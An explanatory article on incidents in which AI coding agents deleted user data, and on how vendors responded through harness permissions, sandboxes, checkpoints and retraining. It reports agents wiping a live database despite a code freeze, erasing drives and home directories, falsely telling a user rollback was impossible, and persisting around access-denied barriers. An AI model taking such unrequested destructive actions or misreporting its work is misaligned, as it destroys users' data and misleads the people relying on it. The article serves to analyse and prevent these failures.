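# Retraining the Model or Tightening the Harness: How Vendors Fixed Coding Agents That Destroyed Data

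## How a coding agent works and where it can be fixed

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a computer. A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a failing test, in ordinary English. The agent then reads the code, changes it and runs the test, repeating these steps until the test passes. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and the agent on Replit, a platform for building apps, all work roughly this way. They run the same commands a programmer would type, including some that delete data. Since mid-2025, several agents have destroyed data that nobody asked them to touch, including a live database on Replit and some Codex users' home directories, the folders that hold their personal files and settings.

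Every coding agent has two parts. The *model* is the neural network that proposes what to do next. Its behavior comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and can refuse them. In the words of Anthropic's glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." After an agent deletes data, the vendor can retrain the model, change the harness, or do both.

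### The agent loop

The model and the harness take turns in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, and Claude Code's is much the same. The harness first combines the vendor's instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request into a single text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a request for the harness to do something. A command-line tool call is a short piece of structured text that gives the command and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

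The model only produces text, and the harness carries out every deletion. Because the harness is ordinary software, a vendor can rewrite it without changing the model. The model also depends on its prompt for information about the files. If a folder holds the only copy of something valuable and nothing in the prompt shows that, the model has no direct evidence that the folder matters.

### One deletion, from request to recovery

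Suppose a developer keeps the code for a web shop in a folder called `shop` in their home directory. The folder contains `build`, which the developer can regenerate in a minute, and `uploads`, which holds the only copy of customers' photographs. The developer asks the agent to delete whatever the project no longer needs, and the model proposes `rm -rf uploads`.

The command `rm` removes files, `-r` extends the removal to a folder and everything in it, and `-f` skips any request for confirmation. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* explains, in its account of one real case, that the command deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. The web shop is invented, but vendors have long expected this sort of misreading. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, lists among its risks an assistant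 that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files.

A *destructive action* is a command that deletes or overwrites data the user wanted to keep. By that definition, `rm -rf uploads` is destructive and `rm -rf build` is harmless. Much of the difficulty in catching destructive commands is that their text doesn't show what the user wanted to keep. An *overeager action* is a step the agent takes to finish its task that goes beyond what the user allowed. Many destructive actions are also overeager, but an agent can overstep without destroying anything, for instance by publishing code the user meant to review first.

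**The proposal.** The earliest place to stop the deletion is the model itself. *Retraining* means changing the model's weights to alter its behavior, whether in the current model or its successor. Vendors can do this with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. A better-trained model might list the contents of `uploads` or ask the developer about it before proposing anything, which would leave no bad command for the harness to catch.

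**The permission check.** After the model proposes the command, the harness runs it, holds it for approval or blocks it, depending on a setting called the *permission mode*. The outcomes below come from Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the Claude Code manual page for this setting, and assume a terminal session in which the user has saved no rules of their own. The symbol `~` stands for the whole home directory.

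| Mode in Claude Code | `rm -rf uploads` | `rm -rf ~` |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | The command runs | Claude Code asks the user |
| Auto | A second model approves or blocks the command | Claude Code asks the user, and refuses if two minutes pass without an answer |
| Bypass permissions | The command runs | As in auto mode, unless the user has switched this check off |

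The question in the manual row is an *approval prompt*, which asks the user to allow one action before it runs. The second model in the auto row is an *automated reviewer*, which approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default. Its reviewer has instructions to block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, so it should stop the deletion of `uploads`. OpenAI's Codex also has a reviewer, and users can let it answer approval prompts for them.

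A *planning-only mode* lets the agent read and propose changes but not make them. Had the developer started in one, the deletion should have appeared in a written plan, and the developer could have struck it out. At the other extreme, *full-access mode* has no sandbox and no approval prompts. Claude Code's version, called bypass permissions, keeps a few checks, such as the one in the last column of the table.

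Users can add their own rules on top of the mode. Claude Code checks rules that deny an action first, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow it, and applies the first one that matches. A rule against `rm` would block the deletion of `uploads` in every mode. But such rules match the text of the command, and a model can delete a folder without using `rm`. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of the command the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program."

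**The sandbox.** A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, on the files and network an agent can reach. Any attempt to write outside it fails, however the model phrased the command, even if the attempt comes from another program that the command started. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical limits, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them.

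According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands change files only in the agent's working folder and its subfolders. If the agent is working in `shop`, the command `rm -rf ~` would not delete anything in the home directory outside `shop`, but `rm -rf uploads` would delete the `uploads` folder inside it. The sandbox has to leave the project exposed because a coding agent must be able to change the project's files.

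**Execution and recovery.** When `rm` succeeds, it normally prints nothing. The harness adds the empty result to the prompt, and the loop continues with no sign that anything has gone wrong. A *checkpoint* is a saved state of files, and sometimes of a database, taken before the agent changes them, and *rollback* means returning to a checkpoint or a backup. Claude Code automatically checkpoints changes the model makes through its file-editing tools, but Anthropic cautions that these checkpoints don't track files changed by shell commands such as `rm`. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can't checkpoint remote databases either. The photographs are lost unless the developer has a separate backup or saved them in a version-control system such as Git.

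So a developer who works in accept-edits mode, with the sandbox on and checkpoints running, still loses `uploads`. The mode and the sandbox both allow the command, and the checkpoint doesn't include `uploads`.

### Weights, software and written instructions

OpenAI's *system cards*, the documents it publishes with its models to report their tests and known risks, separate changes to the model from changes to the harness. *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* has a chapter on the safety training that OpenAI applied to the model itself, and *GPT-5.3-Codex* lists the agent's sandbox under product-specific mitigations.

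A harness fix can ship sooner than a model fix. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, a report by OpenAI's Codex team on complaints about the product, gives a small example. When the model failed to apply an edit to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could cause trouble if something interrupted the agent between the two steps. OpenAI planned to improve future models so that they would stop doing this and, as a stopgap, to add mitigations within the coming week to limit risky sequences of edits.

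The *developer message* sits between the weights and the software. It contains the standing instructions that the vendor puts before the user's request. Codex inserts one at the start of each conversation. According to Bolin, it states what the sandbox permits, when the model should ask the user for permission and which folders the model may write to. A vendor can rewrite it in an afternoon. The message has an effect because of earlier training. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company aims for its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Codex gives a developer message more weight than a user's.

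Changing the developer message therefore changes the model's behavior, much as light retraining might, but without changing any weights. However, nothing enforces the message. If it forbids deleting anything outside the project and the model proposes such a deletion anyway, only the permission check or the sandbox can stop the command. Anthropic makes the same point about written instructions in Claude Code, which "shape what Claude tries to do" but don't change what the harness allows. Vendors still use this middle option. Techzine reported that after GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in July 2026, OpenAI began updating the developer message, guiding more users toward safer permission settings and adding further safeguards.

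Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the fixes differently. It groups training with written instructions and automated reviewers, because all three are probabilistic, and contrasts them with hard boundaries such as sandboxes. This grouping has some merit. An automated reviewer is part of the harness in the sense that a vendor can add one without retraining the model that does the work, and the harness will refuse whatever the reviewer blocks. But the reviewer is still a model and will miss some commands, so users can't rely on it as they can on a sandbox.

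### Expected loss

Anthropic's engineers also split the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. That split can go further. The formula here is this reference's own simple account, and all the numbers in it are invented:

**Expected loss = N × p × (1 − c) × D × (1 − r)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Number of commands that agents run | 1,000,000 | Users, by giving agents more or less work |
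| p | Share of commands that are destructive | 1 in 100,000 | Retraining lowers it, and a better developer message may |
| c | Share of destructive commands caught before they run | 0.5 | Approval prompts and automated reviewers raise it |
| D | Damage that each uncaught command can do | $10,000 | Sandboxes lower it |
| r | Share of the damage recovered | 0.8 | Checkpoints and backups raise it |

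Suppose a million commands include ten destructive ones, and approval and review catch five. If the other five do $50,000 of damage and rollback recovers $40,000 of it, the expected loss is $10,000 per million commands.

If retraining halves p, the loss falls to $5,000. A vendor could get the same result by raising c from 0.5 to 0.75, halving D, or raising r from 0.8 to 0.9. All four changes reduce the loss equally, so the choice depends on how much each costs, how soon it can reach users and how much it interferes with their work.

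The arithmetic also leaves out how users respond. If they trust the retrained model more and run three times as many commands, the loss is $15,000, 50% more than before the fix. In this example, any more than a doubling of use would raise the loss above its original level. Users may still be happy, because each command is twice as safe and they get three times as much work out of the agent. But a vendor that counted deletions would find more of them than before the retraining.

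The other factors aren't independent either. More commands can mean more approval prompts, and answering many prompts brings on *approval fatigue*, a decline in attention that lowers c. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the prompts they saw. That figure doesn't measure c, since most of the commands were presumably fine, but it suggests that approval had become routine. Sandboxes lower D, but they also let users stop checking each step. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported 84% fewer prompts in the company's own use. Fewer prompts may leave more attention for each one that remains, but a deletion inside the sandbox, like that of `uploads`, may now go unchecked.

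Retraining can raise D because people give models access to more valuable things as the models become more reliable. Anthropic's engineers write that Claude now routinely gets enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

Using an average cost can also mislead. If nine of the ten destructive commands in the example cost $1,000 each and the tenth, which wipes a database, costs $91,000, the average is still $10,000. But if review catches five of the $1,000 commands and misses the database wipe, the damage before recovery is $95,000, while the formula gives $50,000. With the same 80% recovered, the loss is $19,000, and it would be far higher if no checkpoint covered the database.

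## The failures of 2025 and what each vendor changed

### A code freeze on Replit

Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he spent nine days *vibe coding* an app for SaaStr, which means he described the app in ordinary English and left the code to Replit's agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, by the eighth day he was complaining about unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data, though he still liked trying out ideas with the agent.

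Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but only through written instructions to the agent. He told it to make no more changes without explicit permission, and SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven separate warnings in capital letters. Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze, so the harness would still run commands that violated the freeze.

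On the ninth day Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. In SaaStr's account, the agent's database queries came back empty and it then ran destructive commands. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had "panicked." This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation in its prompt and from what people typically write after making a mistake. The Stack adds that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so the cause of the deletion remains uncertain.

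The deletion reached live data because Replit apps used the same database for development and for customers, as Sawers (2025) reported that week in *From vibe coding to vibe planning*. Lemkin's team had assumed that the preview version of the app had its own database.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that rollback wouldn't work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reverses database changes along with code, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollback. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data manually, while SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup.

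If Lemkin had accepted the agent's claim that his data could not be recovered, he would have lost it even though Replit had a usable backup on its servers. He told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew about AI, he would have challenged the claim.

The Stack was less sympathetic, calling "production" a grand word for a pet project built in days and suggesting that Lemkin should have read the manual. He probably should have, but Replit sold its agent as a safe tool for everyone, and a customer who can't write code would have trouble telling when an agent is wrong about databases.

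### What Replit shipped, and when

Lemkin posted about the deletion on Friday, July 18. On Sunday Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X that it was unacceptable and "should never be possible." He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, pointed to a one-click restore for a whole project, and promised a planning-only mode. Fortune lists rollback improvements among the changes, and SFist reports that Masad offered Lemkin a refund.

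The first change was the separate databases, which Replit released on July 21, three days after Lemkin's post, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of Replit's blog. The release was a beta for new apps only. Existing apps, presumably including Lemkin's, had to wait for Replit to migrate them.

Three days is fast for a change to how every app stores its data, and Replit may well have started before Lemkin lost anything. An undated company post, summarized in Plushcap's *Replit Safe Vibe Coding*, also announces separate databases, along with an operating-system sandbox to stop the agent from accidentally erasing key files. If that post came first, Replit spent the three days releasing something it had nearly finished. Either way, the fix addressed the clearest cause of the loss. The agent cannot modify the production database, according to *Development and production*,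 a page of Replit's current documentation.

Part of Replit's restore fix was telling people about a feature that already existed. On July 29, eleven days after Lemkin's post, Replit described a system that automatically saves a project's entire state and can restore an earlier one. According to SaaStr, a checkpoint now held the database and the conversation with the agent as well as the code.

Replit also gave the agent access to the company's documentation to address the false statement about rollback. The company's blog mentioned this change on July 29, and its changelog entry *August 1, 2025* (2025) listed it alongside a redesigned database screen that made development and production easier to tell apart. Documentation access is the change closest to a written instruction, and SaaStr said only that the agent would "presumably" describe recovery options accurately from then on.

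The planning-only mode took longest. Replit was still planning it on July 29 and listed it in the changelog for September 5, 49 days after Lemkin's post (Replit, 2025). Sawers (2025), in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*, treats it as fulfilling Masad's promise. Anthropic had quietly added a plan mode to Claude Code in June, a month before either of the July failures, so Replit didn't invent the idea in response to the deletion.

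A planning-only mode also probably doesn't solve the problem Lemkin complained about. Tom's Hardware expected that a code freeze would now hold. SaaStr disagreed, saying the mode would have let Lemkin keep asking questions safely during the freeze but wouldn't enforce one. SaaStr seems right, because a freeze is supposed to protect the project whatever anyone does, and with a planning-only mode the agent can change things again once the user switches back to building.

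Lemkin's first reaction to Masad's list was "Mega improvements - love it!" Two days later he was more guarded, writing that agents "cannot be trusted" and that anyone using one must know exactly what data it can touch, but he kept using Replit. His warning is consistent with the fixes Replit chose, since neither separate databases nor a better restore makes the model less likely to propose a bad command.

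### Gemini CLI and the folder that wasn't there

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, lost his files the same month, after he asked Gemini CLI to move them out of his Claude coding folder. He described himself as a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding," according to a Mashable report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*.

The agent's command to create the destination folder failed, but the model issued a series of moves into the folder as though it existed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the failure to July 21 and records that the moves overwrote all but one of the files.

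The loss occurs because, when the destination folder doesn't exist, a move can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. If there is no folder called `archive`, moving `a.txt` to `archive` produces a file called `archive`, and moving `b.txt` there can replace it. After twenty such moves, only the twentieth file remains. None of these commands looks like a deletion, so a rule against `rm` would never have applied.

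The agent diagnosed the failure differently. It wrote that the folder command had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location. Readers quoted the passage on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and frontpage reproduces it. The agent added that its security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder, which was now empty. If that was accurate, the harness had let the agent lose the files and then blocked it from looking for them outside the folder.

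The two accounts leave open whether the model or the harness failed. If the command failed silently, the harness gave the model an empty result and no direct sign of trouble. A harness that always reported whether a command had succeeded would fix that problem. If the error message was in the prompt and the model misread it, better training is the more natural remedy. The incident database describes a misinterpretation, which points to the model. But one programmer in the Hacker News discussion reported having seen coding tools that didn't tell the model when a terminal command had failed. Listing the destination folder before the first move would have exposed the error in both cases, and a vendor could add this step through training, a written instruction or a check in the harness.

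Gupta filed the case as issue 4586 on the project's GitHub page, where users report bugs. Google hadn't responded when Mashable published its report, and neither that report nor the incident database describes a fix. Google may still have made one. *An important update*, Google's 2026 post announcing that Antigravity CLI would replace Gemini CLI, reports 6,000 merged code contributions to the older tool. One of them could easily have addressed failed folder commands without being covered in the press.

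### A wiped drive in Antigravity

Google launched Antigravity, a separate platform for coding with agents, on November 18, 2025. Nine days later it erased a drive belonging to a Greek photographer and graphic designer who gave only the name Tassos M. He knew a little web programming and wanted a program that would let him rate his photographs and sort them into folders by rating.

While clearing the project's cache of temporary files, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026). On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. The agent should have targeted a folder within the project, but `d:\` refers to the whole D: drive. The command also bypassed the Recycle Bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed, although Tassos had most of them on another drive.

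The user had been running Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that other Reddit users blamed him for this and that he accepted part of the responsibility. He blamed the tool's maker for the rest, saying the tool had no guardrails "against obviously dangerous commands."

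That is a reasonable complaint even about a mode meant to avoid interruptions. Users who turn off approval prompts are usually tired of confirming harmless commands, which doesn't mean they want the agent to erase a drive unasked. A harness can detect a command to delete the root of a drive far more easily than it can tell which project folders matter. Checking for that command would add almost no prompts, because hardly anyone needs it while writing software.

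In a statement to The Register, Google said it took such issues seriously and was "actively investigating" what had happened, but it didn't announce a fix. On Google's developer forum, a post titled *CRITICAL BUG* reports that Antigravity wiped a user's C: drive on July 21, 2026. If this single account is accurate, whatever Google changed after November didn't prevent this kind of deletion in every configuration.

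### Claude Code and the home directory

After losing his files to Gemini CLI, Gupta wrote that he was ready to pay for Claude because it didn't accidentally delete files. In the discussion that frontpage reproduces, one reader asked why he was so confident, and others described Claude deleting files they had wanted to keep. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* gives the fullest account of much larger losses that three users reported between October and December 2025. Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion, but it identifies the reports and the commands.

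The first report came on October 21 from Mike Wolak, a developer running Linux inside Windows. He said Claude Code had started deleting from the root, the top of the file system. The operating system blocked the deletion of its own files, filling the log with thousands of "Permission denied" messages, but every file Wolak owned was gone. He had left approval prompts on, but according to Docker, Claude Code failed to detect what the command would expand to before he approved it. gentic.news' *Claude Code's File Deletion Track* instead describes the damage as a wiped home directory.

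In a case reported on November 28, Claude Code created a folder literally named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, replaces an unquoted `~` with the path of the user's home directory before `rm` starts, so the command deletes the home directory instead of the folder. Putting quotation marks around the name would have prevented this. A user who wanted the odd folder gone might well have approved the command.

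The best-known case followed on December 8. A Reddit user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old project, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is the home directory. The user lost documents, years of projects and the Keychain, where a Mac stores passwords, after which Claude Code could no longer log in. After reading the log, Claude identified the stray `~/` as the error (quoted in Willison, 2025). Docker's article discusses Claude Code's bypass permissions mode at length but doesn't establish that this user had it on.

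Anthropic labeled Wolak's report as a bug and a security matter. According to gentic.news, it had released a relevant fix, Claude Code's sandbox, on October 20, one day before the report, but users had to turn it on themselves. With its default limits, the sandbox would have kept the December command from touching anything outside the working folder. Anthropic therefore mainly needed to get the sandbox running on these users' machines.

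By spring 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code also asked for confirmation before catastrophic removals in bypass permissions mode. The same update loosened other protections in that mode, letting the agent write to Git's folder and to shell settings files without asking. Anthropic also tightened its permission rules, according to its changelog. A rule that allows `rm` no longer covers certain macOS system paths, and a rule that allows the search command `find` no longer lets the agent use it to delete files unprompted. These changes, especially the first, fit the failures of late 2025, but Anthropic doesn't name an incident in the notes as the reason for any of them.

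### The Kiro outage

In December 2025 an outage hit Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services customers what they are spending. Docker says Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, caused it by deleting and rebuilding a production environment. Docker makes this claim in a single sentence previewing its next article, which is weak evidence for the cause. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show whether the model made a poor choice or somebody gave the agent more access than its task required. Retraining would address the first problem and narrower permissions the second. If Kiro did delete the environment, it may well have had both problems.

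### Announced fixes and their timing

No vendor announced a change to a model's training in the responses described above. Masad's list covered only the harness and the documentation, and Replit's agent ran on another company's models anyway. Google said it was investigating the Antigravity report. Anthropic's documented changes concern permissions.

Vendors may also have retrained their models without saying so. Changelogs list harness changes one by one, but a new model changes in many ways at once, and its developer can train it to avoid destructive commands without mentioning the deletions that prompted the work. Anthropic and Google both build their own models and could have done this after any of these reports.

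Day counts in the table start from the first public report, which for Replit is July 18. "By" marks the date a source shows the fix in place, so it may have shipped earlier. A dash means the coverage discussed here gives no fix or date.

| Case | Cause | Fix | Type | Days until announced | Days until shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Development and live data shared one database | Separate databases | Separation | 2 | 3, in beta for new apps |
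| Replit | The agent wrongly ruled out rollback | Improved checkpoints and restore | Recovery | 2 | By 11 |
| Replit | The agent lacked Replit's documentation | Access to the documentation | Written instruction | By 3 | By 11 |
| Replit | Nothing enforced the code freeze | Planning-only mode, a partial answer | Permission | 2 | By 49 |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | The agent moved files into a folder it had failed to create | — | — | — | — |
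| Antigravity, November 2025 | A cache deletion targeted the whole drive, with approval prompts off | None announced; Google said it was investigating | — | — | — |
| Claude Code, October–December 2025 | Deletion commands reached the root or home directory | Prompt for catastrophic removals, with no stated link to these cases | Permission | — | By spring 2026 |
| Kiro, December 2025 | The agent deleted a production environment, according to Docker | — | — | — | — |

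## Training a model to avoid destructive actions

None of the vendors in the 2025 cases announced retraining a model because of them. In November 2025, however, OpenAI began publishing details of such training for the models that run in Codex. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to avoid "data-destructive actions" and how it tested the result. OpenAI kept running the test on later models, so its published scores cover ten models over eight months.

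According to OpenAI, a request as mild as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can involve a dangerous command. Its examples are `rm -rf` and three Git commands. `git clean -xfd` deletes every file in the folder that Git isn't tracking. `git reset --hard` discards edits the user hasn't saved to Git's history. `git push --force` replaces the history on a shared server with the agent's version, which can wipe out a colleague's work. Programmers have good uses for all four, so a vendor can't simply train a model never to run them.

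### A simulated user who edits the same files

OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across edits that a user had made during a *rollout*, which is a complete attempt at a task from the first prompt to the final answer. Such edits are common because many programmers keep typing while the agent works. The model reads a file, the user changes it, and the model later finds lines that it didn't write. If the model then reverts the file to the version it read, it erases the user's work.

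OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the training. It described this in only a few sentences, so the steps below fill in the gaps with the usual reinforcement learning procedure. The web shop is again a made-up example.

1. The trainers give the model a copy of a project and a task. Here, the shop's checkout page rounds prices wrongly and a test fails.
2. While the model works, a "user model" makes conflicting edits. It might change the rounding rule in the very file that the model is rewriting.
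3. The model runs into the edit and responds. In some rollouts it reverts the file, and in others it works around the change.
4. A grader scores the rollout. OpenAI gave the model positive reinforcement if it had not reverted the user's changes. The model presumably also earned something for fixing the bug.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that the choices made in high-scoring rollouts become more likely. The model then tries again, with other projects and other edits.

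The size of the reward for keeping the user's edits matters a good deal. Suppose finishing the task earns 1 point and keeping the edits earns a bonus of *b* points. The percentages here are invented.

| What the model does | Chance of finishing | Chance of keeping the edits | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverts the edits and carries on | 90% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Works around the edits | 60% | 80% | 0.6 + 0.8*b* |
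| Stops without changing anything | 0% | 100% | *b* |

With no bonus, reverting the edits scores 0.9 and working around them scores 0.6, so training teaches the model to revert. Once the bonus *b* passes 0.375, working around the edits scores best. If *b* goes above 3, the highest-scoring policy is to do nothing, which leaves the user's files unharmed but the bug unfixed. A vendor wants a bonus between these limits, but the limits depend on the tasks and change as the model improves.

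### What the avoidance scores measure

OpenAI built a test to check whether the training had worked. It scores each model from 0 to 1 on "destructive action avoidance," which is apparently the share of runs in which the model leaves the user's work intact.

| Model | Avoidance score | First published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 |
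| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (0.88 when OpenAI reran it in July) | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | July 2026 |

Between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, the failure rate fell from 34% to 12%. The gains between individual models don't support crediting that whole drop to training with a simulated user. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model for which OpenAI describes this training, scored 0.05 above GPT-5.1-Codex. But GPT-5.1-Codex had already gained 0.04 over its own predecessor, and OpenAI doesn't mention any such training for it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training again, with a gain of 0.01.

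The big jump, to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) repeats the account of the simulated user almost word for word, but adds that OpenAI had put extra instructions into the Codex command-line tool telling the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later disclosed that the company had tested earlier models with additional prompting of this kind. If that includes the February test, the 0.88 reflects the written instructions as well as the weights, and outsiders can't separate the two. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to work without the extra prompting, and its largest version scored 0.83.

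The test also covers only part of the problem. OpenAI says it measures whether a model can finish its work without overwriting user changes and data that the testers have planted. Most of the 2025 failures were of other kinds. Claude Code deleted a home directory because of a stray `~/`, and Gemini CLI moved files into a folder that didn't exist. A model could score 1 on avoiding conflicts with a user's edits and still make either mistake.

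A model that did nothing would presumably score 1 too. In July, OpenAI addressed this by also reporting how often a model completes the task correctly without overwriting the user's work. GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting the user's work in 88% of runs, but it also completed the task correctly in only 44%. The tasks are hard, so many of the failures to complete them are probably ordinary bugs. Still, an avoidance score alone makes a model look more useful than it is.

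Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the rise to 88% but said the other 12% should still worry users. That 12% is the failure rate in runs where testers planted a conflict, and most real commands don't meet one. Suppose that one command in 10,000, an invented rate, conflicts with a user's edits. A million commands then produce 100 conflicts. An agent that scores 0.66 overwrites someone's work in 34 of them, and an agent that scores 0.88 does so in 12. In the expected-loss formula, *p* falls from 3.4 to 1.2 per 100,000 commands.

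The risk of a loss adds up quickly for a user who regularly runs into conflicts. If conflicts were independent, a model that scores 0.88 would have a 28% chance of getting through ten of them without a loss (0.88^10). At 0.66, the chance would be below 2%. Real conflicts aren't independent, because a working habit that confuses the model once will probably confuse it again, which would concentrate the losses on fewer people.

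### Undoing hours of work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced a harder test. An agent that has worked for a long time may have to undo its own changes in a project that the user or another agent has also been changing, so it has to keep track of which changes were its own. OpenAI trained its models to track and undo their own changes after long rollouts while protecting simulated user work. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) extended the results.

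| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the ordinary test, clearly ahead of GPT-5.2-Codex. In these runs it did worse than GPT-5.2-Codex, preserving the user's work only 8% of the time. What it had learned about leaving a user's edits alone evidently didn't carry over to a long cleanup.

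The increase from 0.08 to 0.53 is the best evidence in these cards that training can change this behavior, because it followed training aimed directly at the task. But the effect can be narrow, since a model trained on a similar situation had done badly before OpenAI trained for this one. Even GPT-5.5 lost user work in 43% of runs.

When a long session nearly fills the space available for the prompt, Codex has the model summarize the conversation, clears it and starts again from the summary. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI found that performance dropped as the number of these summaries in a session grew. If a summary leaves out who changed which file, even a careful model may be unable to tell its own edits from the user's.

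### Rewarding a model for finishing

Training can also cause the failures. A coding agent becomes useful partly because reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks, and a model that gets past obstacles completes more tasks. But a grader that checks only the final result will reward the model for getting past any obstacle, whether it is a problem the model should solve, such as a missing library, or a restriction that exists for a good reason.

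*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes a small but clear example, in which Codex deleted files and recreated them. Codex edits files with a tool called `apply_patch`. The model supplies a patch listing the lines to remove and add, and the tool applies it if it fits the file. If it doesn't fit, the harness prompts the model to try again. The model can get around the problem by deleting the file and recreating it, which OpenAI called "correct in the limit," meaning that the right file ends up on the disk if all goes well. But if the user interrupts after the deletion or the next patch also fails, the file is missing.

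OpenAI doesn't explain where the habit came from, but ordinary reinforcement learning could easily produce it. A rollout that deletes a file and recreates it correctly would get full marks from a grader that runs the project's tests, and presumably few training rollouts include a user who stops the agent between those two steps. The habit is even riskier when someone else is editing the file. A patch may fail because the user has changed the file since the model last read it. If the model then recreates the file from its older copy, the user's change is lost even if nothing interrupts the agent.

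In the same report, OpenAI wrote that it had designed GPT-5-Codex to be "very persistent" while explaining a different complaint, that the model kept retrying slow commands with longer and longer time limits. Persistence is useful because users don't want to leave an agent working for an hour and find that it gave up at the first error. But a failed patch, a slow command and a permission error caused by a deliberate restriction all appear in the model's prompt as obstacles. Unless training scores persistence differently in these cases, the model is unlikely to learn to treat them differently.

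OpenAI promised both a quick harness fix and better behavior in future models. The harness could, for instance, keep the old file until the new one is complete, which would help people using the current model. Retraining might remove similar behaviors that nobody has reported yet. The system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out 18 days after this promise. Its section on destructive actions covers conflicts with user edits but doesn't mention deleting and recreating files, though OpenAI may have trained against that anyway.

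### Training against overreach

By September 2026, OpenAI had given a similar diagnosis of its own models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes misbehavior in coding mainly to overeagerness to complete the task and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. It also reports that OpenAI penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in training when they come up in other tasks.

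One test in that card measures persistence directly. Each run begins just after the model has hit a barrier it should respect, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had finished, so the model can't have practiced on it. Astra's rate is still high, though most of the situations were low-stakes.

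Another test allows an unusually direct comparison between switching to a new model and adding written instructions. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplace software, including email, project management and sales tools, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must stop and get the user's approval.

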